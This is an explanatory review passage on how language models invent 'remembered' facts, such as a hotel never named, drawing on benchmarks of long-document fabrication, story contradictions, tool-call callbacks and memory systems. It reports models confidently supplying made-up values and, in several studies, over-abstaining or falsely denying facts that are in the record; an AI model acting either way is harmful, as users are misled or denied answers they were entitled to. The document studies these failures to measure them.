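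Replacing the error with the correct fact worked no better than replacing it with a different wrong one. Among the 97 answers that the model continued after both kinds of replacement, 54.6% had no later errors after the correct fact and 60.8% had none after the wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the original error had been suppressing knowledge the model possessed, the correct fact should have worked better. The models also gave the right answer to only 2 of the 111 questions when asked afresh, so they had almost no such knowledge to suppress. Sadi and colleagues offer two possible reasons why both kinds of replacement reduced later errors. Any replacement may interrupt a chain of elaboration, or some of the later errors may have been separate inventions that were less likely after the new wording.

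This resembles an unsupported callback more closely than Zhang and colleagues' test, which used facts the models knew. A model without the record has no correct hotel name to suppress. After inventing the Grand Plaza, it may add a stay in June and a balcony room because they fit. Replacing the hotel's name might remove some of these details, but nearly half the answers in the experiment still contained a later error with the correct fact in place. Stopping the model before it writes the first invented detail is safer. The numbers are rough, since 72 of the 111 answers came from one fairly small model, ALLaM-2-7B.

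In a separate experiment, Sadi and colleagues examined what models do with a false statement already in the context, comparing Pythia with Mamba at five sizes. Pythia, like most deployed systems, uses attention, which lets it draw directly on any earlier position in the text. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries forward a compressed summary of the earlier text. Both families were trained on the same text, which makes the comparison more informative than one between unrelated models.

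The test covered 111 facts, such as the capital of Australia. The researchers hid a false version ("Sydney") among unrelated true statements and then asked about the fact. The largest Pythia model repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 cases and the largest Mamba model in 566. With 1.4 billion weights, Pythia repeated it in 648 cases and Mamba in only 186. Pythia also repeated more falsehoods when the comparison included only facts that both models knew, so the gap wasn't due to Mamba knowing more. Mamba could usually find a planted fact when the text was its only source. The exception was the smallest pair of models, which the researchers set aside because both often failed to do this.

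These results are weaker evidence about assistants than the raw numbers make them appear. The prompts included worked examples that asked the models to answer only from the text, so a model that repeated the falsehood was also following instructions. All the models were base models with at most about 3 billion weights, and the two families differ in more than attention. The prompts also contained the false answer, so the models could copy it, whereas the hotel request contains no name. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens after a model invents a name than of why it invents one. Once the Grand Plaza is in the conversation, an attention-based model will probably treat it as an established fact when the user's next message mentions "the hotel".

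### Missing information and information out of reach

A model sometimes answers wrongly even though it has the right information. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* calls these errors semantic illusions, after a well-known puzzle that asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people say "two" although they know it was Noah's ark. The study tests for semantic illusions by asking the question again in different words, with different instructions and with different settings for choosing the next token, without adding any information. If at least one attempt produces the right answer, the error is a semantic illusion. If none does and the model never expresses uncertainty, the error is a confabulation.

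The researchers applied this test to factual questions that two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, had answered wrongly. When the instructions didn't mention uncertainty, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. When one of the instructions allowed the model to say "I don't know", the share of confabulations fell to 4%, and 32% of the errors became expressed uncertainty. This is encouraging for callbacks because it suggests that a model will often admit ignorance if allowed to. But a question counted as uncertain if the model expressed doubt in even one attempt, so the figures don't show that a model would admit ignorance reliably.

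The two types of error also respond to different remedies. Methods that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only about 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge did better on confabulations, correcting about 20%. That is still low, and the researchers suggest that success depends on whether the added material contains the missing fact. By the same logic, retrieving ten old conversations about travel won't help an assistant if none of them includes the hotel's name.

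A lucky guess can count as knowledge in this test. Suppose the user stayed at the Grand Plaza, and a model without the record names it 12% of the time. The chance that it does so at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. If it does, the error would count as a semantic illusion, although the model never had the information. This may also have inflated the study's count of semantic illusions, because the typical question in that group was answered correctly in fewer than one in five rewordings.

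Large models often fail to produce facts about the world that they have stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared and asked it to continue or to answer a question. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, both since superseded, had stored 95–98% of the facts. But without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts when asked ordinary questions. A model counted as recalling a fact only if it succeeded on all four questions about it, including two that reversed the direction. For example, it had to name both the club where Oasis played their first gig and the band that played its first gig at that club. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had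 stored but couldn't recall directly.

Reasoning can't recover a hotel stay that was never in the model's weights. Calderon and colleagues found that models, after reasoning, correctly answered some questions about facts they didn't seem to have stored. The researchers suggest that the models may have inferred or guessed these answers, and warn that relying on such answers may promote hallucinations. A model that reasons about the hotel request without a record of the stay can likewise only make an educated guess, perhaps from the user's budget and destination, and the extra reasoning may make that guess more convincing.

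Rephrasing the hotel request or having the model reread the conversation can therefore help only if the name is in the context and the model overlooked it. Neither step adds information, so if the name isn't there, the assistant has to search saved conversations or ask the user.

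## Invented history in long documents and stories

In a long conversation, a model may overlook the hotel's name or never receive it. If the messages no longer fit in the context window, the software may replace the older ones with a summary that mentions "a trip to the coast" but leaves out the Harbour Hotel. A request for the same hotel as last time is still a supported callback, because the full record of the conversation contains the name. But the model is in much the same position as if the user had never named a hotel, and it may invent one in the same way.

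### Questions about things the documents don't contain

To count the facts a model invents about a long text, researchers must know exactly what the text contains. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, ensures this with a method called RIKER, in which a program first fills a database with made-up facts. For a set of leases, these include the parties, the dates, the rents and the clauses that each lease lacks. The program then uses templates to turn the database into documents, varying the style and the order of the sections. Because the database holds every answer, a program can also grade the replies, so no language model writes the documents or judges the results.

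*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) applied the method to 35 models with publicly downloadable weights. Some of the questions were trap questions, which asked about a person, company or other entity that appears in no document, or about an optional detail that a particular document omits. The fabrication rate is the share of trap questions that a model gets wrong.

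All 35 models answered questions about 32,000 tokens of documents. Twenty-six also answered questions about 128,000 tokens, and 11 about 200,000. Roig ran each model eight times at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens). The table gives each model's lowest fabrication rate across the four temperatures, so rates in ordinary use would usually be higher.

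| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35% | 7.36% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 25.30% | 29.79% | 26.02% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | not tested |

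All eleven models that took all three tests fabricated more at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000. Their median rate was about the same at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens (23% and 22%) but rose to 41% at 200,000. The increase varied widely between models. GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next had identical rates on the shortest documents, but on the longest ones GLM 4.6 failed most of the trap questions and Qwen3 Next failed about one in ten. No model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens, but that exaggerates the effect of length, because five of the seven models that had stayed below 10% at 32,000 did not take the longest test.

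A model that is good at finding facts may still invent them. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B each scored about 90% on questions that a single document could answer, but on the trap questions GLM 4.5 Air fabricated 3.37% of the time and Llama 49.50%. So a test of how well an assistant recalls hotel names from long chats would reveal little about what it does when there is no name to recall. Size explains little of the difference in fabrication, since the 8-billion-weight and 405-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 both fabricated less often than the 70-billion-weight version. Roig suspects that the difference comes from training. Longer text can make models worse at both finding facts and avoiding fabrication. GLM 4.6's score on answerable questions fell from about 95% at 32,000 tokens to 58% at 200,000.

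Trap questions are explicit, which should make them easier than many callbacks. A question about a tenant's rent includes the tenant's name, so the model can search the documents for it and find that it is missing, but "Book the same hotel as last time" contains no name to search for. In Roig's test the documents are also the whole record, whereas an assistant may have saved conversations outside its context. The fabrication rates are therefore good evidence that models invent answers when a long text has none, but they don't estimate the hallucination rate for callbacks. Roig, who works for Kamiwaza AI, tested no proprietary models and notes that nobody has replicated the findings with another method.

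### The cost of "Don't make it up"

An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to invent anything. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, measured how this instruction affects correct answers. They tested four inexpensive models on Balzac's novel cycle *La Comédie humaine*, condensed to ten lengths up to each model's maximum, with made-up facts inserted at ten different depths. The models took quizzes of 30 questions. Some questions asked for a fact the text stated, some for a conclusion that followed from the facts, and some for information the text did not contain.

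The standard instructions told a model to infer the most logical answer if the text did not state one. The stricter version added "Don't make it up" and told the model to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the information was missing. The table shows average scores under the standard instructions, then under the stricter ones.

| Model | Stated facts | Inferences | Missing information |
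|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4% → 98.0% | 98.5% → 98.9% | 86.5% → 87.0% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 96.4% → 90.3% | 95.8% → 92.1% | 74.1% → 89.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 78.7% → 78.8% | 58.5% → 58.0% | 83.2% → 82.4% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 99.4% → 98.7% | 93.6% → 94.0% | 86.7% → 91.2% |

The instruction did almost no harm to three of the models, although only DeepSeek among them improved much. ChatGPT-5-mini improved the most on missing information but got worse on other questions. With texts at its maximum length of 272,000 tokens, its score on missing information rose from 73% to 90%, while its scores fell from 89% to 72% on stated facts and from 88% to 68% on inferences. On long texts, the instruction therefore largely replaced invented answers with false denials, in which the model replies "Not mentioned" about a fact that is in the text.

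Ebrahimzadeh and Salili point out that a model that refused every question would score 100% on missing information, and they suspect that refusals inflated ChatGPT-5-mini's score on long texts. Refusals probably don't account for the whole gain, because the model still answered most of the other questions correctly. The stricter instructions both forbid invention and give the model an acceptable way to abstain, and the second change might provide most of the benefit. The researchers expect that gentler wording would recover some correct answers but also cause more inventions, though they did not test this.

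The scores under the standard instructions show how often models overlook a fact in their context. At maximum length, Gemini and DeepSeek answered 99% of the questions about stated facts correctly, but Claude 4.5 Haiku, whose limit was about 175,000 tokens, answered only 68% correctly. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also report total failures for some arrangements of scattered facts, but each of those results comes from a single quiz and is much weaker evidence.

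### Stories that contradict themselves

When a model writes a long story, it writes both the earlier events and the later passages that refer back to them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, built a test called ConStory-Bench to measure how often the two conflict. It has 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. The model writes freely from a minimal plot in 751 of them, continues an opening in 432, expands an outline in 422, and writes what happens between a given beginning and ending in 395.

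Another language model, o4-mini, searches each story for contradictions and quotes the conflicting passages. It sorts the errors into 19 types in five categories: timeline and plot, characters, the rules and geography of the story's world, factual details such as names and eye colour, and narrative style. In one story, a box of books is labelled "Donations - 1983" in the grandmother's handwriting. Later a character recalls that the grandmother gave the books away when the character was in middle school, in the late 1970s. The donation did happen in the story, but the character remembers it in the wrong decade.

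| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average story length (words) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 0.113 | 9,050 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.528 | 4,949 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.541 | 3,724 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 |
| Kimi K2 (2509) | 1.300 | 3,227 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 1,442 |

Most errors were in factual details or the timeline. Models usually had the highest error rate when writing freely from a minimal plot. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, made 0.67 errors per 10,000 words when writing this way and 0.39 when continuing an opening. When a character's memory conflicted with the story, the original fact appeared on average about a fifth of the way through the story and the conflicting passage about two-fifths.

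Li and colleagues also measured how uncertain two Qwen models were as they wrote. In passages with errors, the models' entropy was 12% and 19% higher than in the stories as a whole, meaning they spread their probability more evenly over possible next tokens. The researchers suggest that a system could check the earlier text when entropy is high, before it continues writing.

The error counts are probably too low. Li and colleagues had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 deliberate errors, and their checker found 550 of those errors. Two professional novelists who read the same stories found, on average, fewer than a fifth of the errors.

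### How singing became humming

In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) adapted ConStory-Bench for stories of up to 100,000 words and compared two ways of carrying information from one chapter to the next. With RollSum, the model rewrites a running summary after each chapter, then writes the next chapter from the outline and the summary, without the earlier chapters. With NSTAgent, the model keeps structured notes on the characters' current circumstances, past events and unresolved plot threads, and adds or replaces individual entries after each chapter. It can also search and reread the earlier chapters.

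In one story, the hero, Kaelen, carries a prophecy-stone that sings whenever it meets another of six chosen heroes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote one version with running summaries, and an error developed over several chapters (Wan and Chen number them from 0):

1. In chapter 2, the stone sings for a hero called Nerys. The narrator describes the sound as "a hum".
2. In chapter 3, the stone sings again, this time for Cyra.
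3. The model keeps rewriting the summary. Just before chapter 8, the summary includes the statement that the stone "has never sung for him; it only pulses warmly", and it describes the stone's sound as humming.
4. The model writes chapter 8 from this summary and announces that "for the first time since the Ember-Scar it began to sing."

None of the steps before chapter 8 looks like a blatant invention. "Humming" was a fair paraphrase, since chapter 2 uses the word, and "never sung for him" could mean that the stone sings only for other people. But once the summary no longer included the plain statement that the stone had sung, the model had no way to detect that its claim in chapter 8 was false. The summary ran to 2,644 words, so lack of space did not cause the omission. "For the first time since" is also an unusually difficult callback to get right, because it implies that something did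 not happen in any chapter in between, and only the full text can confirm that.

In the version with structured notes, the model recorded the singing for Nerys and for Cyra as separate past events, and both entries were still in its context when it wrote the later chapters. The judge found one contradiction in the last seven chapters of that version and ten in the last eight chapters of the other version.

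Summaries can also lead to false precision. In a 100,000-word story by GPT-5.6 Luna, Dr Vale says in chapter 13 that she was born in 1961. A later summary gives her birth year as "approximately 1963", and chapter 38 gives her date of birth as 6 February 1963. The model turned a vague and incorrect year into a full date, much as an assistant might turn "the same hotel" into the Grand Plaza.

Structured notes had the clearest advantage over running summaries in long stories. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the two methods were about equal at 10,000 words, with 6.8 contradictions per 10,000 words for structured notes and 6.7 for running summaries. At 100,000 words, the rates were 7.2 for structured notes and 9.4 for running summaries. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, structured notes did better at every length. Part of the benefit came from tools for searching, rereading and correcting earlier chapters. In DeepSeek's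 20,000-word stories, the full system produced 8.4 contradictions per 10,000 words, compared with 9.4 without the notes and 9.8 without these tools.

These rates are more than ten times what Li and colleagues found for an earlier DeepSeek model. Most of the difference is probably due to the judge. Wan and Chen used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, and it reported a contradiction in 25% of control passages that contained none and often counted a single contradiction several times. The comparison between the two methods is therefore more trustworthy than the rates.

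Structured notes can also make an error permanent. In a 10,000-word horror story by GPT-5.6 Luna, Bishop Armitage orders an exorcism in the opening chapter. In chapter 4, the model called him Bishop Haldane and used that name in its notes, and the name Armitage never appears again. The model could have searched the opening chapter, but it hardly ever used search. With running summaries, the model gave the bishop one name throughout, and the judge found 6 contradictions in that version, compared with 15 in the one with structured notes. Wan and Chen chose this story because it was the worst result for structured notes with that model and length, so it isn't typical.

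They propose checking each new entry against the source chapters before the system relies on it. The check would have to include the earlier chapters, because chapter 4 itself supports the name Haldane. Assistants that write their own notes about a user face the same risk.

### When an invented past is legitimate

Fiction writers often invent earlier events. A detective may mention a brother for the first time in chapter 9, and readers will easily accept that he exists. Yet Li and colleagues instructed their judge to look for characters who recall events, people or places "never mentioned before in the narrative". If the judge applied that rule literally, it would count much ordinary backstory as error.

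A better test would separate new backstory from mistakes about the existing text. The test below is an original proposal, and nobody has tried it yet. Suppose a model writes in chapter 9 that the detective learned to pick locks from her brother.

- The invention is legitimate if the record leaves room for it, meaning that nothing in the first eight chapters rules out such a brother.
- It is an error if the record contradicts it, for instance because the detective says truthfully in chapter 2 that she is an only child.
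- It is a hallucinated memory if the model claims that the brother was already in the text when he was not. If the author asks where he first appears, and the model answers "In chapter 3, at the funeral," the model has invented a passage, however acceptable the brother may be as backstory.

Whether the record leaves room for an earlier event can depend on how fully it covers that moment. Suppose a character says, "As I told you at dinner, I'm leaving." If chapter 5 gives the whole dinner conversation without that remark, the line contradicts the record. If chapter 5 skips most of the dinner, she could have said it then. A gap in a summary does not show that the record leaves room. The claim about the prophecy-stone fitted the summary and was still wrong, so the model has to apply the test to the full text.

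Some contradictions are deliberate. Characters lie and misremember, and a twist may overturn what readers believed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not distinguish such cases from mistakes. An assistant helping with a novel often can't tell them apart either, so it should show the author both passages and ask which one to keep.

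## Measuring how often models invent the missing fact

To count hallucinated memories, researchers need conversations whose full content they know, in which some messages refer back to something that was said and others to something that wasn't. Several published tests come close to this, but they measure different things, and their percentages are easy to misread.

### Matched callbacks

A sound test would use pairs of conversations. Researchers would write one in which the user mentions a stay at the Harbour Hotel, then make a copy without the name or any clue to it. Both versions would end with "Book the same hotel as last time." Since the rest is identical, any consistent difference between the replies must come from whether the name appears.

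| Reply | Hotel in the record | Hotel not in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Books the Harbour Hotel | Correct recall | Hallucinated memory, right by luck |
| Books the Grand Plaza | Distorted recall | Hallucinated memory |
| Asks which hotel the user means | Needless abstention | Correct abstention |
| "You never mentioned a hotel" | False denial | Correct abstention |
| "Sure, I'll take care of it" | Vague acceptance | Vague acceptance |

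Vague acceptance needs its own category because the model has neither supplied the missing fact nor declined to. Counting it as abstention would make an evasive model look careful, and counting it as invention would be too harsh. The researchers could ask a follow-up question, such as "Which hotel did you book?", and classify the second reply. They could also separately measure the query rate, which is how often the model searches the record before replying.

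The supported callbacks are needed because, as in the tests with false presuppositions, a model that denied everything would otherwise score perfectly. Xue, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories*, show how much always abstaining can inflate a score even when some questions do have answers. They asked two language models questions about incomplete logs of commands sent to devices. The visible part of the log settled the answer to 104 questions and left 203 open. A simple program that abstained whenever a log was incomplete was right about all 203 open questions and wrong about the other 104, so it scored 66%, while the language models scored 29% and 32%. A test should therefore report results for supported and unsupported callbacks separately.

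It also needs enough different callbacks. If a model invents nothing in reply to n independent unsupported callbacks, its true hallucination rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 14 callbacks this limit is 19%, and for 100 it is about 3%. Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, a test of memory systems, applies this reasoning to 14 questions about dubious claims planted in a user's email. One system asserted none of the claims in 42 answers, but it answered each question three times, so Spencer calculates the limit from 14. Repeating a question shows how consistent a model is, but reveals little about how it would answer other questions.

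### 5%, 25% or 50%

Suppose a model answers 200 callbacks, 160 supported and 40 unsupported, and gets 20 wrong. In 10 of the wrong answers, all to unsupported callbacks, it confidently invents a fact. In the other 10, it denies a fact that is in the record. Someone could truthfully report that the model invents facts in 5% of all its answers, 25% of its answers to unsupported callbacks, or 50% of its wrong answers.

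| Inventions as a share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 10 / 200 | 5% |
| Unsupported callbacks | 10 / 40 | 25% |
| Wrong answers | 10 / 20 | 50% |

The hallucination rate, as defined here, is 25%. The 5% figure depends on the mix of questions and would fall to 2.5% if the researchers added 200 supported callbacks that the model answered correctly. The 50% figure depends on the model's other mistakes. If the model stopped denying real facts, inventions would make up 100% of its errors, even if it invented no more than before.

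Published figures differ in the same way. Roig's fabrication rate for long documents is a share of the trap questions alone, so it corresponds to the 25%. Atmakuru and Goyal counted false sentences in a model's reasoning, and Li and colleagues counted contradictions per 10,000 words of a story. Neither figure can be converted into a rate per callback.

Spencer reports two of these figures for the same answers. As in Roig's method, a program first generates the facts, but a language model then writes the fictional user's chats and emails that contain them. The questions come from the program's list of facts about the user's life. Each memory system gave 972 answers about histories of up to nine weeks.

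The most accurate memory system combined a full store of facts and events with a short overview written by a model, and searched the store again for each question. The least accurate used vector search, which retrieves the saved records most similar to the question.

| | Layered system | Vector search |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of 972 | 132 | 263 |
| Wrong answers that gave a specific detail | 124 | 165 |
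| Wrong answers that were abstentions | 8 | 98 |
| Wrong details as a share of all answers | 12.8% | 17.0% |
| Wrong details as a share of wrong answers | 93.9% | 62.7% |

When the layered system was wrong, it almost never abstained, so the user had no warning. It still gave fewer wrong details overall than vector search because it made half as many errors. Wrong details appeared in 12.8% of its answers (a 13.6% error rate × the 93.9% of errors that contained a wrong detail), compared with 17.0% for vector search (27.1% × 62.7%).

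The table counts only abstentions that the judge marked wrong, presumably because the record contained the answer. A system that finds more answers makes fewer of these mistakes, so the layered system's low count doesn't show that it would fail to abstain when the record contains no answer. Most of the questions did have answers, so many of the wrong details were probably distorted recall, and neither percentage is a hallucination rate.

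The claim that the layered system invents least also depends on the judge. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers for the main results. When Spencer had a stricter DeepSeek model judge them all again, all four memory systems in the comparison gave wrong details in about 23–24% of answers. Wrong details still made up a much larger share of the layered system's errors than of vector search's (85.4% against 62.5%). The finding that the most accurate system seldom abstains when it is wrong is therefore firmer than the claim that the layered system invents least. An independent test of the layered system's lead would also be useful because Spencer developed the system and released it as open-source software.

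### "Same as last time"

The published test closest to the hotel request is *TOOLHAYSTACK* (Kwak, Kim and colleagues, 2025). It tested assistants that carry out requests by calling software tools, each of which needs certain values, such as a city and a date. Each conversation contained many separate tasks, so the assistant had to pick out what mattered from a lot of irrelevant text. All of this text was in the context, and the assistant had no memory store to search.

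In 164 of the conversations, the user refers to a value they never gave as if they had already given it, with a phrase such as "same page as last time". The assistant should ask for the value. In the 79 easy cases, the other tasks have nothing to do with the missing value. In the 85 hard cases, the conversation contains something similar, such as a key for one company's service when the user now refers to a key for another company's.

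In one of the hard cases, the user wants a list of the websites that share an address with a suspicious one. The user asks the assistant to use the page number they "talked about last time", although the two had never discussed one. GPT-4o-mini requested page 3 and DeepSeek-V3 requested page 1.

Other conversations in the benchmark contain supported callbacks, where the user refers to a value they did give earlier. The table compares the share of correct tool calls in those conversations with the share in conversations where the value was missing.

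| Model | Value in the conversation | Value missing, easy | Value missing, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 70.97% | 29.11% | 24.71% |
| Grok 3 beta | 64.52% | 15.19% | 20.00% |
| GPT-4o | 63.44% | 21.52% | 20.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.91% | 27.85% | 18.82% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 54.84% | 27.85% | 31.76% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.69% | 11.39% | 8.24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.39% | 12.66% | 12.94% |
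| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.16% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

No model responded correctly to even a third of the unsupported callbacks, and three models trained specifically to call tools scored zero on both kinds. An assistant can also fail by choosing the wrong tool, so these scores don't measure hallucination alone. Kwak and colleagues sorted the errors and found that, in the easy cases, more than 75% of those made by general-purpose models involved a value that appeared nowhere in the conversation. The nine proprietary models failed an average of about 81% of the easy cases, which suggests that they made up a value in roughly 60% of them (75% of 81%).

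That is the nearest available estimate of a hallucination rate for callbacks, but it is rough. It combines averages over several models and counts default values as errors. Page 1 is a sensible guess when nobody has specified a page, and it is less serious than an invented page 3 or an invented hotel. But the estimate leaves out cases where the assistant took a value from an unrelated task and used it as the one from "last time", which is also a hallucinated memory. The zeros may partly reflect models that never produced the response the scoring required. Each model ran only once, and newer models have since replaced them all.

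Asking the models to reason step by step mostly made them worse at noticing the missing value. Kwak and colleagues tested this on five models, and the score fell in eight of the ten comparisons. DeepSeek-V3, for example, dropped from 27.85% to 17.72% in the easy cases. The same instruction helped all five models combine several values that the user had given.

### Unmentioned and contradicted facts

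Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, tested direct questions instead of requests. They used the conversation histories of 20 users from HaluMem, an earlier benchmark for hallucinations in memory systems. Besides 635 real facts about the users, they prepared 100 questions about things a user never mentioned and 100 with a premise that the history contradicts. If a user stayed at the Harbour Hotel, the first kind of question might ask for their dentist's name, and the second might ask what they liked about their stay at the Grand Plaza. They repeated the questions as the histories grew.

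The researchers compared 13 systems. Three were models that read the whole history, and the other ten used various kinds of search or memory store to select material for the same model, GPT-4o-mini. The table shows seven of them.

| System | Unmentioned fact: hallucinated | False premise: corrected | False premise: abstained | False premise: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 0.7% | 14.6% | 82.5% | 2.7% |
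| AMem | 2.6% | 20.1% | 78.3% | 1.1% |
| MIRIX | 2.9% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 18.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.8% | 79.8% | 15.2% | 6.4% |
| HippoRAG v2 | 5.2% | 80.2% | 11.7% | 11.1% |
| SimpleMem | 7.6% | 74.0% | 13.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 10.4% | 88.6% | 8.4% | 3.9% |

(The categories for false premises overlap slightly, so some rows add up to more than 100%.)

Mem0 seems to abstain too readily, judging by the other columns, although it looks like the safest system in the first. It declined to answer 82.5% of the questions with a false premise, even though the history contained what it needed to correct the user. Telling someone who stayed at the Harbour Hotel that there is no information about their stay comes close to a false denial. Mem0 also had the lowest accuracy of all 13 systems on real facts early in the histories, at 32.4%. Qwen3.5, by contrast, was best at correcting false premises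 and worst on unmentioned facts, although its figure of 10.4% on the latter is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3% to 21.3%.

The instructions to the answering model matter as much as the memory system. When Long and colleagues gave several systems a common prompt, HippoRAG's abstention rate on unmentioned facts rose from 57.5% to 96.5%, but its rate of correcting false premises fell from 80.2% to 33.8%. Replacing the answering model, GPT-4o-mini, with Gemini 3 Flash while keeping the same memory store raised Mem0's rate of correcting false premises from 14.6% to 59.8%.

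The rates in the first column are the closest measure of the hallucination rate as defined here, and they are far below the 60% estimated from the tool-calling test. Newer models can't explain the difference, because GPT-4o-mini failed about 71% of the easy cases and 87% of the hard ones in Kwak and colleagues' test, but in *MemTrace* it hallucinated in reply to at most 8.6% of questions about unmentioned facts with any memory system. The form of the task probably accounts for much of the gap. A model can answer "Who is my dentist?" with "I don't know", whereas a tool call has an empty field that the model must fill before it can carry out the request. The prompts and scoring also differ, so nobody can say how much each factor contributes. But the hotel request is more like the tool call than the question, so a low hallucination rate on questions is weak evidence that a model will ask which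 hotel the user means.

*MemTrace* also helps explain wrong answers to supported questions. A simple search found the session containing the answer for 279 of 300 questions about real facts, but the system had still answered 220 of those 279 incorrectly. When the researchers gave the answering model the relevant memory directly, it answered most such questions correctly. A wrong answer to a supported callback therefore doesn't show that the fact was hard to find.

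A simpler design gives the model finished statements to judge. For *DIALONG*, Bianchi, Aslan and Saito (2026) collected 100 long conversations, with an average of 117 true and 81 false statements about each. The model receives 40 statements at a time and is asked to mark the true ones, but it can also answer that it is unsure. When a conversation is too long for the context window, the researchers cut off the beginning, so the model must judge some statements without the relevant text.

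The paper appeared in 2026 but tests GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its results are mainly of historical interest. Both models' accuracy fell sharply once the relevant session was out of view. GPT-4's precision, the share of statements it marked true that were true, stayed high, and Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model recognised what it didn't know. But a model can also achieve high precision by marking very few statements true. As in Hu and colleagues' test, the false memory is supplied in writing, so a model could reject it and still invent a hotel when it has to book one.

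### Correct answers without evidence

An assistant can also give the right answer without having the evidence for it. Suppose its context includes the user's stay at the Harbour Hotel in March, but the software has dropped the messages from May. The Harbour Hotel is the most recent stay in the context, but the user may have stayed somewhere else in May. If they didn't, a grader who compares the reply with the full record will count "the Harbour Hotel" as correct recall, even though the context didn't establish that the March stay was the last one.

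Xue and colleagues designed their device logs to measure this problem. A log might break off after someone switches a device to channel A. The researchers count the answer as open only if they can construct two complete histories that are identical up to the break but lead to different answers. Here, the device stays on channel A in one history, and a later command switches it to channel B in the other. Some incomplete logs still settle the answer. For example, if the entries are in chronological order and continue past noon, they show which channel the device was on at noon.

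The instructions told both models to answer "UNDETERMINED" if the visible log and the rules didn't settle the question.

| | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Log settles the answer (104 questions)** | | |
| Correct answer | 83 | 77 |
| Abstention | 4 | 23 |
| **Log leaves the answer open (203 questions)** | | |
| Abstention | 7 | 21 |
| Answer that happens to match the full history | 87 | 85 |
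| Any other answer | 109 | 97 |

A grader with only the full history would have marked 181 of Qwen's answers correct, including some to 13 further questions that the researchers couldn't classify. Almost half of those 181 answers lacked sufficient evidence, as did almost half of DeepSeek's 172 matching answers.

The models' abstentions also depended little on whether the log settled the answer. DeepSeek abstained on 22% of the questions it could have answered from the log and on only 10% of those it couldn't. For Qwen, the figures were about 4% and 3%. The two groups contain different kinds of questions, so the comparison isn't exact, but a model that could detect missing evidence would have abstained more often on the questions the log didn't settle. An earlier experiment replaced the decisive outcome with the word "WITHHELD". Qwen abstained on 1 of 160 such questions and matched the hidden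 answer on 72.

These results are poor estimates of how assistants behave with real users, because the logs are artificial and both models ran with reasoning switched off and had to keep their answers very short. The results do show that a test of callbacks must check each memory against the text the model could see. "Last time", "the latest version" and "as we finally agreed" are especially risky test items, because each is accurate only if nothing relevant happened later.

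Models can also answer correctly from general knowledge. Spencer cites a MemGym benchmark finding that leading models answered 70–85% of its diagnostic questions without the record when the questions involved real people and places. Using invented names prevents most of this, and researchers can measure what remains by testing a model without the record. In Spencer's test, which uses fictional facts, a model with no memory still scored about 16%, although some of those points probably came from questions where abstaining was correct.

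Even with a list of planted facts, researchers may not know everything in the record. In Spencer's test, a second model checked that the chats and emails included every planted fact, but it didn't check whether the writing model had added others, as it did in at least one case. An added fact could support a callback that the researchers believe is unsupported.

Spencer also gave a model the complete text and asked it to answer all 220 questions, to remove any that the text didn't support. It failed on 5, where the only evidence was something another person had written, such as a relative's email, and the model did not treat that as fact. Researchers need to decide whose word the assistant should accept before they start counting, because that determines whether such a callback is supported.

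### Unreliable judges

Spencer's test and *MemTrace* both use a language model to grade the replies, and such a model makes mistakes. Grading is also unreliable in LoCoMo, a widely used test of memory for long conversations. Spencer cites an audit by Penfield Labs that found serious errors in 99 of LoCoMo's 1,540 reference answers. The audit also found that a model acting as judge accepted about 63% of deliberately wrong answers. A judge that lenient could easily record an invented hotel as a correct memory. The audit has not been peer reviewed, but its materials are public.

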